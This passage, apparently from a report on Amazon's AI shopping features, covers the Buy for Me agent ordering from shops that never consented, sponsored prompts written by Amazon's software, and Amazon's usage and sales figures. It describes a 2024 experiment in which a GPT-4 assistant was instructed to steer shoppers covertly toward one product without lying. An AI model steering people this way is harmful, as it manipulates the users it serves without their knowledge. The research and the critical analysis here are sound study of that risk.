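| Bobo Design Studio | A vinyl sticker with a photo of trousers | The shop has never sold trousers |
| Bobo Design Studio | Products that were out of stock or deleted | Chua cancelled orders and gave refunds |
| EC Design, a Minneapolis jeweller | A silver ring described as gold | The owner had it removed before anyone ordered |
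| Sammy Gorin, a New York artist | Paper goods from her wholesale site | Gorin feared tax bills and lower profits |
| Mochi Kids | Clothes from a brand that bars sales on Amazon | Stewart had to reassure the brand |

Gorin's case is the hardest to reconcile with Amazon's statement that it takes product information from the public parts of a shop's website. Gorin keeps her wholesale prices in a password-protected section, where retailers must file a certificate before they can buy free of sales tax. She still bought one of her own wholesale products through Buy for Me. Modern Retail does not explain how this was possible. The agent may have followed a direct link that the password did not cover, which would mean that the shop's security had a gap and that Amazon failed to recognise a wholesale page.

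Amazon also says it checks that a product is in stock and its price is accurate. Chua's orders for deleted products suggest that this check did not always work. The orders came through her shop's own checkout, so the products were probably still available there in some form, perhaps at old web addresses that people browsing her site would no longer find.

Chua set up a survey for other affected businesses. It had 145 replies when Modern Retail wrote about it, and 187 by midday on January 6, the day Bloomberg Law published *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). Bloomberg also interviewed six owners, Modern Retail five and the *Financial Times* four, with some overlap.

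These numbers can't show how common the problem was. The survey drew people who had heard of Chua's video and were annoyed enough to reply, and nobody appears to have checked each answer. But owners who never searched Amazon for their own brand and never received an order would not have known to complain. Even 187 shops are only about 0.05% of the 400,000 merchants that Amazon counted two months later, but Amazon has not published how many of them agreed to take part.

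Some of the owners objected to the listings regardless of accuracy. Emi Moon, who sells digital art in Cleveland, did not want customers to associate her brand with Amazon. Karla Hackman, a jewellery artist in Santa Fe who works alone, said she might not be able to handle 100 orders at once.

De Liu, a professor at the University of Minnesota's business school, told the Minnesota Star Tribune that Amazon's methods fall into a legal grey area. He said that copying small shops' websites for commercial purposes may break those sites' terms of use. Stewart also worried about copyright in the product photographs. Chua said in January that she was talking to an attorney and other owners about a class action.

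### Amazon's reply and how to opt out

In similar statements to several news outlets, Amazon said it was still testing Shop Direct and Buy for Me. It said the programmes help customers find brands and products that its store does not sell, and help businesses reach new customers and make sales they would not otherwise have made. Amazon said it had received positive feedback. It also said that businesses could opt out at any time by emailing branddirect@amazon.com, and that it would remove them promptly. It added that it had long supported small and independent businesses, and that independent sellers accounted for more than 60 percent of sales in its store.

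The last point does little to answer the complaint, because those independent sellers applied to join, manage their own listings and agreed to Amazon's terms. The claim about extra sales is more relevant. Burzio was pleased with the orders before the complaints started, and a shop that pays no commission could benefit from accurate listings. But the statement did not explain why Amazon had enrolled shops without telling them, and The Star noted that Amazon's spokesperson gave no reason. EcommerceBytes had asked whether Chua's listings contained photos that weren't hers, and received the general statement in reply (*Amazon Scrapes Listings, Places Orders on Indie Seller Stores*). Amazon did say that it doesn't generate AI images of a brand's products, but that does not explain the trousers.

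Hackman emailed Amazon on a Saturday to opt out and found her jewellery gone by Tuesday. After Amazon told Chua it had taken down her listings, she still found empty ones with jumbled titles made of keywords from her originals, and she feared that they would draw searches away from her own site. EcommerceBytes found that shops apparently had to accept both links from Amazon and orders from its agent, or neither.

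Amazon has since given shops more ways to take part. On March 11, 2026, it began accepting product feeds from Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce, companies that already send retailers' catalogues to other sites. A feed updates prices and stock continuously, which should prevent many of the errors in the table. In November, Amazon added the Shop Direct Merchant Workspace, a free website where a merchant can verify its shop, connect its catalogue and check which products are visible to customers. Schock notes that merchants can leave at any time, though a feed company may charge for its service.

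Neither change settles whether shops that never signed up have consented. Amazon already counted 400,000 merchants in Shop Direct when it announced the feeds, so most must have entered some other way. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Shop Direct Expansion Catches Sellers Off Guard* reported after the March announcement that a growing number of independent sellers were discovering they had been included without their knowledge.

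### The charge of a double standard

While its own agent was buying from other retailers' websites, Amazon was blocking other companies' agents from its store. It had blocked agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Retail Gazette. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser was making purchases in Amazon's store for users. In September 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse. Several of the shop owners who spoke to Bloomberg found the contrast ironic, and IBTimes UK ran an article titled *Amazon's AI Hypocrisy*.

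Amazon's statement to the retailers did not address the comparison. During its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon said outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. By that standard, Amazon is consistent as long as its own agent identifies itself and leaves when a shop asks it to. Amazon can also point out that Buy for Me does not need to access a customer's account at the other shop.

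The agent identifies itself to website software. Browsers and bots send each website a short piece of text, called a user agent, that names the program making the visit. Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?*, an entry in a directory of bots, lists Amazon's agent under that name. However, any program can send the same text, and Botcrawl's *Amazon Buy For Me* classes the bot's identity as unverified because its record lacks evidence to authenticate it. The orders also had Amazon's name in the email address. According to one protest post, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash*, sellers could not tell which orders came from Amazon, but Chua and Burzio could once they knew what to look for.

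Amazon's agent gave its name, but that was of limited use to shop owners who had never heard of the service. Chua thought the orders came from scammers, and Shopify, which provides the software for many small online shops, flagged some of Amazon's purchases as possible fraud. Amazon could have prevented most of this confusion by sending each shop a short email before the first order.

The distinction about accounts is better supported. An agent that shops on Amazon for a customer typically works inside that customer's account, which can contain past orders, addresses and stored cards. Buy for Me needs only the details for one purchase. Amazon says it cannot see the customer's other orders from the outside shop. This is consistent with its use of a separate email address for each order, which would not match any account the customer already had there. None of the retailers reported that the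 agent had entered a customer's account. Gorin's wholesale section comes closest, but it was her own restricted area, not a shopper's account.

This difference matters for customers' privacy and security, the concerns Amazon raised against Perplexity, but much less to a jeweller who does not want her work in Amazon's store. Amazon also gets transaction data from each Buy for Me purchase. EcommerceBytes found that Amazon's guidance for merchants forbids the company to use this data for decisions about sourcing, stock levels and prices in its own store. The rule as published there does not mention advertising, and outsiders cannot check whether Amazon follows it. Amazon says it collects no data about what a customer does on the other site after following a plain Shop Direct link.

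Amazon's argument is weakest on the right to refuse. When it launched Buy for Me, it said that brands "have the choice if they want to participate". In practice, Amazon included shops until they asked to be removed, and many did not know they had been included. Amazon applies the opposite rule to its own store, where outside agents need its permission. Shopify had also added a default policy on robots and agents to its merchants' sites to discourage unauthorised copying. If a shop's site had that policy when Amazon's software first accessed it, the shop had arguably already made its decision, although Modern Retail does not report whether the software took account of such policies.

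Buy for Me keeps the customer in Amazon's app and leaves the shop to ship the goods and deal with complaints about a page it did not write. Liu told the Minnesota Star Tribune that merchants in this position "become a warehouse". Amazon could reply that a small shop that publishes its prices online presumably wants to sell, and that asking hundreds of thousands of owners for permission would take years. Search engines also include websites without asking first, but they send people to the shop, as Shop Direct's plain links do.

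Analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that the approach was "very unlike Amazon", which normally has brands apply, invites them or lets them set up their own listings. With the new merchant portal, Amazon could limit Buy for Me to shops that sign up, but it does not appear to have said that it will.

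## Advertising in the assistant's answers

Amazon took no share of Buy for Me purchases at launch, but it earns money from two kinds of ad in the assistant. Sponsored ads are ordinary paid listings that appear in a conversation, such as one of several espresso machines the assistant displays. Sponsored Prompts are suggested questions about an advertised product. When a shopper clicks one, the assistant answers it and the advertiser pays.

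### From free tests to paid clicks

In September 2024, Amazon began adding sponsored ads, its main ad format for search results, to Rufus, according to Stambor's *Amazon quietly brings ads to its genAI search engine Rufus* (2024). Amazon told advertisers that Rufus "may generate accompanying text based on the context of the conversation", as quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*. This meant that from the start, an ad in Rufus could appear with text that the advertiser had neither written nor approved.

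Advertisers had little control over these ads at first. In March 2025, the advertising software company Intentwise wrote in its guide *Explained* that brands could not target ads to Rufus or see which of their ads appeared there. Amazon's reports grouped those ads under "Other" with ads on outside sites such as Pinterest.

Amazon also ran a free, limited US test of Sponsored Prompts, such as "Why choose [brand]'s [product type]?" In *Amazon is Testing Sponsored Ads in Rufus*, Uzunoglu noticed them on product pages. According to PPC Land's *Amazon's AI shopping prompts are now billable* (2026), Amazon opened a wider free trial on November 11, 2025, at unBoxed, its annual advertising conference.

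Amazon started charging for clicks on prompts on March 25, 2026, according to news reports and the company's own announcement, Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Amazon Ads published the announcement on March 10, so the charge was already public when Shopifreaks' *Amazon reveals pricing and measurement details for sponsored ads inside Rufus* (2026) attributed the news to a leaked pitch deck on April 1.

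Amazon moved both kinds of ad into Alexa for Shopping in May. Existing campaigns are automatically eligible for both, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Conversational Ads are a similar format for Alexa+ on Echo devices. If a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras", a sponsored camera appears in the results, and the customer can ask Alexa+ about it or add it to the cart.

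### From an espresso machine search to a charge

Suppose a shopper with a small kitchen searches Amazon for an espresso machine. One manufacturer runs a Sponsored Products campaign, in which it bids for its listing to appear prominently in such searches. It has bid 60 cents, the most it will pay for a click before any adjustments. Its ad appears in the results next to the question "Is this espresso machine good for small kitchens?" The question is a sample from *Amazon Sponsored Products & Brands AI Prompts* (Kumar, 2026), but the bid and the sales figures below are invented.

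Amazon's software, not the shopper or the manufacturer, wrote the question. It drew on the product page, the manufacturer's Brand Store (its own group of pages on Amazon) and data from the manufacturer's ad campaigns. The software uses the campaign's existing settings, such as the searches the manufacturer wants to reach, to determine when to display the question. Amazon has not published how it chooses among possible questions about the same machine.

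The shopper clicks on the question, and an answer opens on the page or in a conversation with the assistant. It might give the machine's width and mention that the water tank is at the front. Uzunoglu reported that the answers in the early test also drew on customer reviews, which could include problems a manufacturer is unlikely to mention, such as a machine being too tall to fit under a cupboard. PPC Land wrote that Amazon uses only product pages, Brand Stores and campaign data, but Amazon Ads ends its own list of sources with "and more", so reviews may still be among them.

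The manufacturer pays when the shopper clicks on the question. Advertisers can't bid separately on prompts, so Amazon prices the click under the same auction rules as the manufacturer's other ads. EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI*, citing The Information, reported that one midsized seller paid around 31 cents for a click on a prompt, compared with 50 to 70 cents for a click on its traditional Amazon ads. Amazon Ads does not explain whether the manufacturer pays again if the shopper then clicks on the product.

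If the shopper buys the machine three days later, the order appears in the manufacturer's report on its prompts, which covers orders within seven days. Suppose 100 shoppers click on the question and two of them buy the machine for $200 each. The manufacturer has spent $31 to get $400 in sales, so its advertising cost of sales, a standard measure on Amazon, is 31 ÷ 400, or about 8 percent. The prompt may be less of a bargain than this suggests, because the two buyers had already found the machine and might have bought it anyway.

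### What advertisers can see and control

| | What Amazon allows |
|---|---|
| Joining | Automatic for US campaigns of the two eligible types, except those of authors and publishers |
| Wording | Amazon's software writes the question and the answer |
| Price | The campaign's existing bid applies |
| Opting out | Advertisers can pause one prompt or turn off all of them |
| Results | Text of the prompt, times displayed, clicks, cost, sales and orders |
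| Conversations | Advertisers get no transcripts |

Amazon lists a prompt in the advertiser's account only after someone has clicked on it. A manufacturer whose machine is too big for a small kitchen may therefore have to pay for at least one click before it learns that Amazon is asking shoppers about small kitchens. The manufacturer can then pause that prompt or, according to a later guide from Intentwise, turn off all prompts. It cannot correct the wording, but it could change the product page that the software draws on.

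Some advertisers already edit their pages in response to prompts, for example by adding reasons for a product's price, EMARKETER reported. They treat the questions as clues to what shoppers ask and how the assistant ranks products, but the clues are weak because software wrote the questions. Many clicks on a prompt do show that shoppers were interested in its subject, but few prompts seem to get many. The seller in EMARKETER's report had received 88 clicks on prompts since the start of the year, which would have cost about $27 at 31 cents each, compared with 500,000 clicks on all its Amazon ads.

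One seller's account doesn't show how prompts perform in general, and EMARKETER was still calling the chatbot Rufus, so the figures probably date from before Amazon put the assistant in the search bar. Early spending was also low, with ads in Rufus taking up about 1 percent of advertisers' search budgets, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon uses its customer base and ecosystem to test AI-powered shoppable video*, which cites Adweek. EMARKETER thought the numbers were low partly because prompts named a specific brand, so they reached people who had already chosen and missed those still browsing.

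### An adviser that sells ads

Amazon describes its assistant to customers as "a knowledgeable shopping expert right at your fingertips" that knows them and their preferences. Amazon Ads tells advertisers that Sponsored Prompts are "your 24/7 virtual product expert". Amazon is thus promising an expert both to the shopper who wants to know which espresso machine suits a small kitchen and to the manufacturer that wants to sell its own machine.

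The wording of a prompt can favour the advertiser even if every statement in the answer is true. "Why choose [brand] shirt?", a sample from the leaked pitch deck, is a request only for reasons to buy, whereas the assistant could answer no to "Is this espresso machine good for small kitchens?" A shopper writing their own question might have asked whether the shirt shrinks. Amazon has not published how often the answers to Sponsored Prompts mention a drawback.

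Amazon has reasons to keep the answers honest. It earns a margin or a commission on any espresso machine the shopper buys in its store, so it loses little if an honest answer leads to a different one. Shoppers may also return a machine that doesn't suit them. But if the answers to a prompt regularly put shoppers off buying, the manufacturer can pause the prompt, and Amazon then loses the income from those clicks.

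Amazon's main argument for these ads is that they are relevant. In a conversation, customers describe what they want in their own words, and Amazon can respond with a suitable product. Amazon Ads gives the example of a parent who tells Alexa they need the best lamp for their child's room. Amazon also has a reason to avoid irrelevant ads, because it charges by the click and earns nothing from an ad that people ignore.

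The lamp example also shows where the argument falls short. The parent asked for the best lamp, but an ad for any decent children's lamp would be relevant. Bids partly determine which lamp gets the paid position, and a better lamp from a company that doesn't advertise can't appear there. The assistant could still include that lamp in its unpaid recommendations, so it matters a lot whether the parent can tell ads from recommendations.

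Amazon Ads reports that almost a fifth of shoppers who engage with a prompt go on chatting with the assistant about the brand, and that Sponsored Brands ads produce 6 percent more conversions when they come with prompts. It does not explain how it measured this increase. More conversions are good for the advertiser, but they don't show that shoppers ended up with products that suited them better.

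Amazon's other defence is that it labels its ads, and both formats have "sponsored" in their names. But Amazon Ads does not say in either announcement how the label on a prompt is worded, or whether it stays on screen once the answer opens. This matters because a shopper may recognise the question as an ad and still take the answer as the assistant's own advice.

### A 2024 experiment on hidden steering

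A label also doesn't address influence that comes from how an assistant talks about products. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, tested how strong this influence could be. Participants chose between two products for a hypothetical purchase after chatting with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4, then among the most advanced language models. The researchers had instructed the assistant to ask about each participant's preferences and then subtly steer the participant towards one of the products, without lying. It promoted one product to some participants and the other to the rest.

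Werner and colleagues estimated that about 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. Participants also found the promoted product 19 percent more attractive. In a survey, 61 percent said they had noticed an attempt to influence them.

The 36 percent figure compares a group for whom the assistant promoted product A with a group for whom it promoted product B. For example, if 68 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second chose product A, the difference would be 36 points. Compared with a neutral assistant, the effect of promoting one product would be smaller, about half as large if both promotions were equally effective. Participants also had no money at stake, so they may have been easier to persuade than someone about to spend $200.

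The reported share of people who noticed the steering may be too high, because asking people whether an assistant tried to influence them can make them suspicious in hindsight. The steering also worked on people who noticed it, though less strongly. If that holds in a real shop, labeling an answer as sponsored would reduce its influence but not remove it.

The experiment is evidence of what a company could do with a shopping assistant. It used secret instructions to promote a product, whereas a Sponsored Prompt is a visible question about one product. Amazon has not published the instructions it gives its assistant, so outsiders can't check whether they favour advertisers. An assistant could also favour some products without being told to. Werner and colleagues noted that training data might cause this. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, a claim of high sales in a product description misled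 several models.

The results are now two years old, and language models have improved greatly since GPT-4. Werner and colleagues expected companies to steer people more effectively than their simple assistant did, because companies have extensive data about their customers. Amazon's assistant can use years of a customer's purchases, while the one in the experiment had only a short chat.

### US rules on disclosure

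Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC applies it to online advertising. In 2002, the agency's staff wrote to search engine companies about how to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones. In an updated letter in 2013, the staff added that a search service that reads results aloud should disclose ads audibly. By that standard, a sponsored camera that Alexa+ recommends by voice would need a spoken disclosure. Both letters are staff guidance on how to comply with existing law.

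Werner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear how Section 5 applied to shopping assistants, and called for a new letter about chatbots. The year before, an FTC attorney had given an informal answer on the agency's website, writing that people should know when an AI product steers them to something because of a commercial relationship.

The search engine letters don't settle how to label advertising in a conversation that begins with a sponsored question, such as the espresso machine prompt. A company can label an ad on a page of results because the ad is a distinct item. But a shopper who clicks on a sponsored question reads an answer by Amazon's software and then asks which other machines would fit. The reply may be ordinary advice, may include another ad, or may continue to favour the first machine because the conversation began with it. The shopper can learn little about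 these later answers from a label on the original question.

Werner and colleagues considered this implicit steering much harder to regulate than ad labelling. An assistant might describe one machine's compact size in three sentences and a rival's in three words without making a false statement that a regulator could challenge. Auditors would also have to ask the same question many times, because a language model's answers vary. The researchers recommended developing tools to detect such steering and using them to certify chatbots.

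### Advertising revenue in 2026

Amazon does not report how much it earns from ads in the assistant. It reports one figure for all its advertising, including ads in its store, on Prime Video and on other companies' sites. In the third quarter of 2026, this came to $19.64 billion, 11 percent more than a year earlier. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that this was below analysts' forecasts. The figures in the table come from *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026), and the growth rates exclude changes in exchange rates.

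| Quarter | Advertising revenue | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $15.69 billion | 22% |
| Q3 2025 | $17.70 billion | 22% |
| Q4 2025 | $21.32 billion | 22% |
| Q1 2026 | $17.24 billion | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | $19.81 billion | 26% |
| Q3 2026 | $19.64 billion | 12% |

Amazon attributed the slowdown mainly to the timing of Prime Day, when sellers advertise heavily. The sale took place in the third quarter in 2025 but moved to the second quarter in most large countries in 2026. Amazon (2026) estimated that this shift reduced its total sales growth in the third quarter by about four percentage points.

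Adding the second and third quarters together removes most of the effect, since each year's total includes one Prime Day. Advertising revenue for the two quarters rose 18 percent, or about 19 percent without currency effects, from $33.39 billion in 2025 to $39.45 billion in 2026. Prime Day therefore explains most, but not all, of the fall from 22 to 12 percent. Amazon also mentioned "a couple other timing factors". It expects fourth-quarter growth "in the high teens", which would still be slower than a year earlier.

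Investors thought another possible explanation was that people were sending outside agents to shop for them and no longer looking at the ads. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Jassy told analysts outside agents were not the cause. The timing supports him, at least for Muse. Meta released it in early September and Amazon blocked it the same month, so it had only a few weeks to affect a quarter that began in July.

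Jassy's statement doesn't show whether Amazon's own assistant affected the result. The assistant's short answers have less room for ads than an ordinary results page, so Amazon could lose more ad revenue than the assistant's ads bring in. Or the assistant may lead people to search and buy more, and so click on more ads. The published total fits either possibility because it doesn't separate clicks in the assistant from clicks on results pages.

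## What Amazon's usage and sales figures show

Amazon has told investors how many people use the assistant and how their purchases compare with those of other customers, but it doesn't report the assistant's revenue.

| Date | Customers | Use compared with a year earlier | Purchases by users compared with non-users | Extra sales per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | 250 million so far in 2025 | Monthly users up 140%, interactions up 210% | 60% more likely to buy | Over $10 billion |
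| February 5, 2026 | Over 300 million in 2025 | – | – | Nearly $12 billion |
| July 30, 2026 | Over 350 million in 12 months | Active users nearly doubled, interactions up more than fivefold | Over 40% more spent per order (US) | – |
| October 29, 2026 | Over 400 million in 12 months | Interactions up 570% | 50% more spent per order (US) | – |

*Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025) reported the first set of figures, from Amazon's call with analysts. The February figures come from Amazon's annual results (Amazon, 2026). The number of customers for July comes from Retail Dive (2026), and the other July figures come from Amazon's second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). The latest figures are from *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon does not seem to have updated its estimate of extra sales since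 February.

### Customers and interactions

The customer totals cover a year or most of one, so a person who tried the assistant once presumably counts the same as one who uses it every day. Monthly or active user counts would better measure regular use, but Amazon has published only their growth.

The two totals for Alexa for Shopping also include people who only used Rufus. The latest total, 400 million, is larger than the population of the United States, so many of these customers must live in other countries, where Amazon mostly kept the Rufus name until November. The total is a fair count of people who have tried Amazon's shopping chatbot under either name, but it doesn't measure how many people the new version attracted.

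Amazon doesn't define "interaction", which could be a typed question, a tap on a suggested question or a whole conversation. An increase of 570 percent means there were 6.7 times as many interactions as a year earlier, which is a lot even for a vague measure. Some of the growth may come from the assistant's new place in the search bar, where a search such as "Compare Kindles" may now count as an interaction.

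The figures are consistent with this explanation. In October 2025, interactions were 3.1 times and monthly users 2.4 times their level a year earlier, so each user had about 30 percent more interactions. In the second quarter of 2026, when Amazon put the assistant in the search bar, interactions per user rose to roughly two and a half times their earlier level. But Prime Day also moved into that quarter in 2026, and customers may have found more uses for a better assistant.

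### Shoppers who were going to buy anyway

Amazon claimed in 2025 that customers who use Rufus while shopping are 60 percent more likely to buy something. Rufus may persuade or help people to buy, but the difference could also be a selection effect, meaning that the people who use Rufus are already more likely to buy.

Suppose shoppers who are ready to buy complete a purchase 50 percent of the time, and shoppers who are only browsing do so 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that the assistant changes neither rate, but shoppers who are ready to buy are more likely to use it, making up 55 percent of its users and 25 percent of everyone else.

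| Per 1,000 shoppers | Assistant users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to buy | 550 | 250 |
| Purchases by these shoppers (50%) | 275 | 125 |
| Browsing | 450 | 750 |
| Purchases by these shoppers (10%) | 45 | 75 |
| All purchases | 320 | 200 |

In this example, users buy 32 percent of the time and non-users 20 percent. Users are therefore 60 percent more likely to buy, the same gap Amazon reports, even though the assistant had no effect on purchases.

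The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect some selection of this kind. One of Amazon's sample requests for Rufus is "Order both pairs of headphones I browsed yesterday." A customer who types this has already decided to buy, but the purchase still counts as one by a Rufus user. People who ask whether a jacket is machine washable are also probably closer to buying one than people who are only browsing. If the assistant mostly attracted people who were unsure what they wanted, however, the 60 percent would understate its effect.

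Outside data have the same weakness. *Amazon's AI chatbot Rufus drove sales on Black Friday* (Perez, 2025) reports figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower on US Amazon shopping sessions on Black Friday 2025. Sessions that included Rufus and ended in a purchase rose 75 percent from the day before, compared with 35 percent for those without Rufus. This might mean only that more people used Rufus that day. If sessions with Rufus rose from 400 to 700 and a quarter of them ended in a purchase on both days, purchases would rise 75 percent, from 100 to 175, even though Rufus had become no better at producing sales.

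### Larger orders

In 2026, Amazon switched to comparing spending per order. This measure leaves out people who buy nothing, but it also has a selection problem, because customers are more likely to ask for advice about expensive items such as laptops than about cheap ones such as bananas.

Suppose purchases people research cost $100 on average and routine ones cost $20. If half of assistant users' orders are researched purchases, their average order is $60. If a quarter of other customers' orders are, their average is $40. Assistant users then spend 50 percent more per order, again without any effect from the assistant. An increase in the gap from 40 to 50 percent between July and October could likewise come from a small change in what people use the assistant for.

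Larger orders don't necessarily mean that customers spend more overall. The assistant can add everything for a pumpkin pie to a cart at once. A customer who places one $60 order instead of two $30 orders spends twice as much per order but the same amount in total.

Jassy made a stronger claim about the figures in July, telling analysts, "We find that everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business," according to Retail Dive. He also said that people who try Alexa+ join Prime at a nearly 25 percent higher rate. But people who try a new Amazon product may well like Amazon more than most people do, which would make them more likely to join Prime anyway.

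### How Amazon estimates extra sales

Amazon claims more with its estimates of $10 billion and $12 billion than with the comparisons, because it calls these sales "incremental", meaning they would not have happened without Rufus. It also calls them "annualized", which usually means that a company has scaled up sales from a shorter period to a full year. For example, if Rufus had added $1 billion in sales in December 2025, the annualized figure would be $12 billion, even if Rufus had added much less than that over the whole year.

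Amazon has not published its method. According to Smith, the estimate uses an internal measure called downstream impact and a seven-day attribution window. ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025) says this window credits Rufus with a sale if the customer started there within the previous seven days. If someone asks Rufus about tents on Monday and buys one on Friday, the purchase would count, but the rule can't show whether the customer would have bought the tent without asking.

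Amazon probably does not credit Rufus with everything its users buy in those seven days. Dividing $12 billion by 300 million customers gives $40 each per year, and a regular Amazon customer spends much more than that. The company must therefore either subtract an estimate of what people would have bought anyway or count only some of their purchases. Only subtracting that estimate would justify calling the sales "incremental".

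Amazon's "downstream impact" metric values a product by what customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after getting it, and its record is mixed. *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Kanebridge News, reports that a team of economists developed the metric in 2011. It worked well for the Kindle, whose owners go on to buy ebooks, but badly for Echo speakers. People familiar with the business said the devices team claimed the top of the estimated range, and former executives said two teams could count the same revenue. For example, if a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV Stick and then joined Prime, both teams could claim part of the subscription.

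Jassy often asked managers for a path to profit that did not rely on downstream impact. Amazon said it would continue to judge each business partly by how it helps the others. The team behind a product has an incentive to choose generous assumptions, and outsiders can't check the ones used in the Rufus estimate, though none of this proves that the estimate is too high.

In April 2025, Business Insider reported on internal planning documents that projected Rufus's profits. According to Smith, Amazon expected Rufus to contribute indirectly over $700 million in operating profit that year and $1.2 billion by 2027, including revenue from ads in its answers. A profit of $700 million on $10 billion in extra sales is a 7 percent margin, about what Amazon earned on all its North American retail business in 2025. The two figures are therefore consistent, but they may share the same assumptions about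 what customers would have bought anyway.

### Estimating an effect without an experiment

An Amazon paper, *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024), describes how the company estimates the extra spending that follows hundreds of customer actions, such as signing up for a programme. The paper doesn't mention Rufus, and Amazon has not said whether it used this method to calculate the $12 billion figure.

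The method starts with around 2,000 pieces of information about each customer, including how recently and how much they have bought. One model uses these to predict the customer's spending, and another predicts how likely the customer is to take the action. The software then subtracts each prediction from what actually happened and fits the equation

spending beyond prediction = β × (action − predicted probability of action) + error

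where the action is 1 for customers who took it and 0 for those who didn't, and β is the extra spending it caused. Take a customer whom the models expected to spend $900 and gave a 30 percent chance of signing up. She signed up and spent $970. Her spending was $70 above the prediction and her action 0.7 above it, so on her data alone β would be $100. In practice, the software estimates β from millions of customers, with more weight on some than on others.

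This removes much of the selection effect, since the software in effect compares customers with similar histories. But it works only if the recorded information covers everything that influences both the action and the spending. A customer whose dishwasher broke yesterday is likely both to ask the assistant about dishwashers and to buy one. Her past orders don't show the breakdown, so the method would credit the assistant with a sale that the broken machine caused.

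More and colleagues compared their method with an older one on more than 100 actions, and the results agreed for 86 percent of them. However, both methods rely on the same assumption, so both could be wrong even when they agree.

### What a randomized trial would add

In a randomized trial, Amazon would choose by chance which customers get the assistant. With enough customers, both groups would contain about the same share of people who are ready to buy or whose dishwashers have just broken, including people whose plans Amazon cannot know.

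In the earlier example, suppose 40 percent of customers use the assistant when they have it. In the group with access, these users buy 32 percent of the time and the others 20 percent, for an average of 24.8 percent. The group without access contains the same mix of people, so it also buys 24.8 percent of the time, and the trial correctly shows no effect.

If the assistant does help, and raises its users' purchase rate from 32 to 35 percent, the average in the group with access rises to 26 percent, 1.2 points above the other group. Since only 40 percent of the group used the assistant, the effect on each user is 1.2 ÷ 0.4, or 3 points. This makes users about 9 percent more likely to buy, whereas Amazon's comparison of users with non-users would give 75 percent.

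A trial that ran for several months could also measure total spending, to show whether the assistant leads to extra purchases or only makes customers buy sooner. More and colleagues use statistical methods because some actions are impractical or too expensive to assign at random. That reason hardly applies here, because Amazon released both Rufus and the AI overviews to some customers before others and could have chosen the first ones at random. It may have done so and kept the results private, but nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of Rufus or Alexa for Shopping.

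### Seven experiments at another retailer

The best public evidence comes from a large cross-border online retailer that mostly sells goods from small businesses. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) analyses seven randomized experiments that the company ran between September 2023 and June 2024, five of which came with detailed sales data.

| What AI did | What the control group got | Sample | Change in sales | Change in share who bought |
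|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% | +1.2% |
| Added product descriptions | The original description, if any | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Wrote phone notifications | Notifications written by staff | 13.7 million customers | No clear effect | +3.0% |
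| Rewrote titles for Google ads | Sellers' titles | 1.2 million products | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The chatbot that answered questions before a purchase is the most similar to Amazon's assistant. Everyone in that experiment had contacted customer service about a product, and the company assigned two thirds of them to the chatbot, so both groups consisted of people who wanted to ask something. The share who bought something was about 6 percent without the chatbot and 7.3 percent with it. The average purchase was 4.5 percent smaller with the chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

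The other group got no answer, which may have discouraged some of them from buying and made the chatbot look better. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared it with human staff. The chatbot alone did about as well as the staff. Customers who had the chatbot with a person as backup spent 11.5 percent more than those served only by staff, although the evidence for this difference is weaker.

Amazon shoppers who don't use the assistant still have search, reviews and product pages, so adding an assistant could have a smaller effect than 16 percent. The search experiment found a gain of only 2.9 percent, and it may be a better guide to AI in a search bar because its control group had a working search engine. However, it covered searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish, which the company's old system handled poorly. Language models have also improved greatly since 2023 and 2024, so a current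 assistant might do better than the systems tested.

Return rates did not rise in the four experiments where the researchers could check, and they fell for the product descriptions and notifications. This is some evidence that AI did not push people into purchases they regretted. New and less active customers gained most, which suggests that AI helps people who find a shop hard to use. Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the AI informed customers better or persuaded them better, and they did not have the chatbot's conversations. Three of the five researchers had worked for the retailer as employees or consultants.

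These results suggest that Amazon's comparisons are poor measures of the assistant's effect. In a fair test, a chatbot made people 22 percent more likely to buy than no help did, far less than Amazon's 60 percent, and it did not make their purchases larger. Amazon's estimate of $12 billion in extra sales is easier to believe. It is about 2 percent of the company's $588 billion in 2025 sales outside cloud computing, close to the gains from better search and product descriptions. The match is only rough, partly because Amazon's revenue includes only its fees on third-party goods, and the company hasn't said whether its estimate includes their full price.

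### Retail growth since the launch

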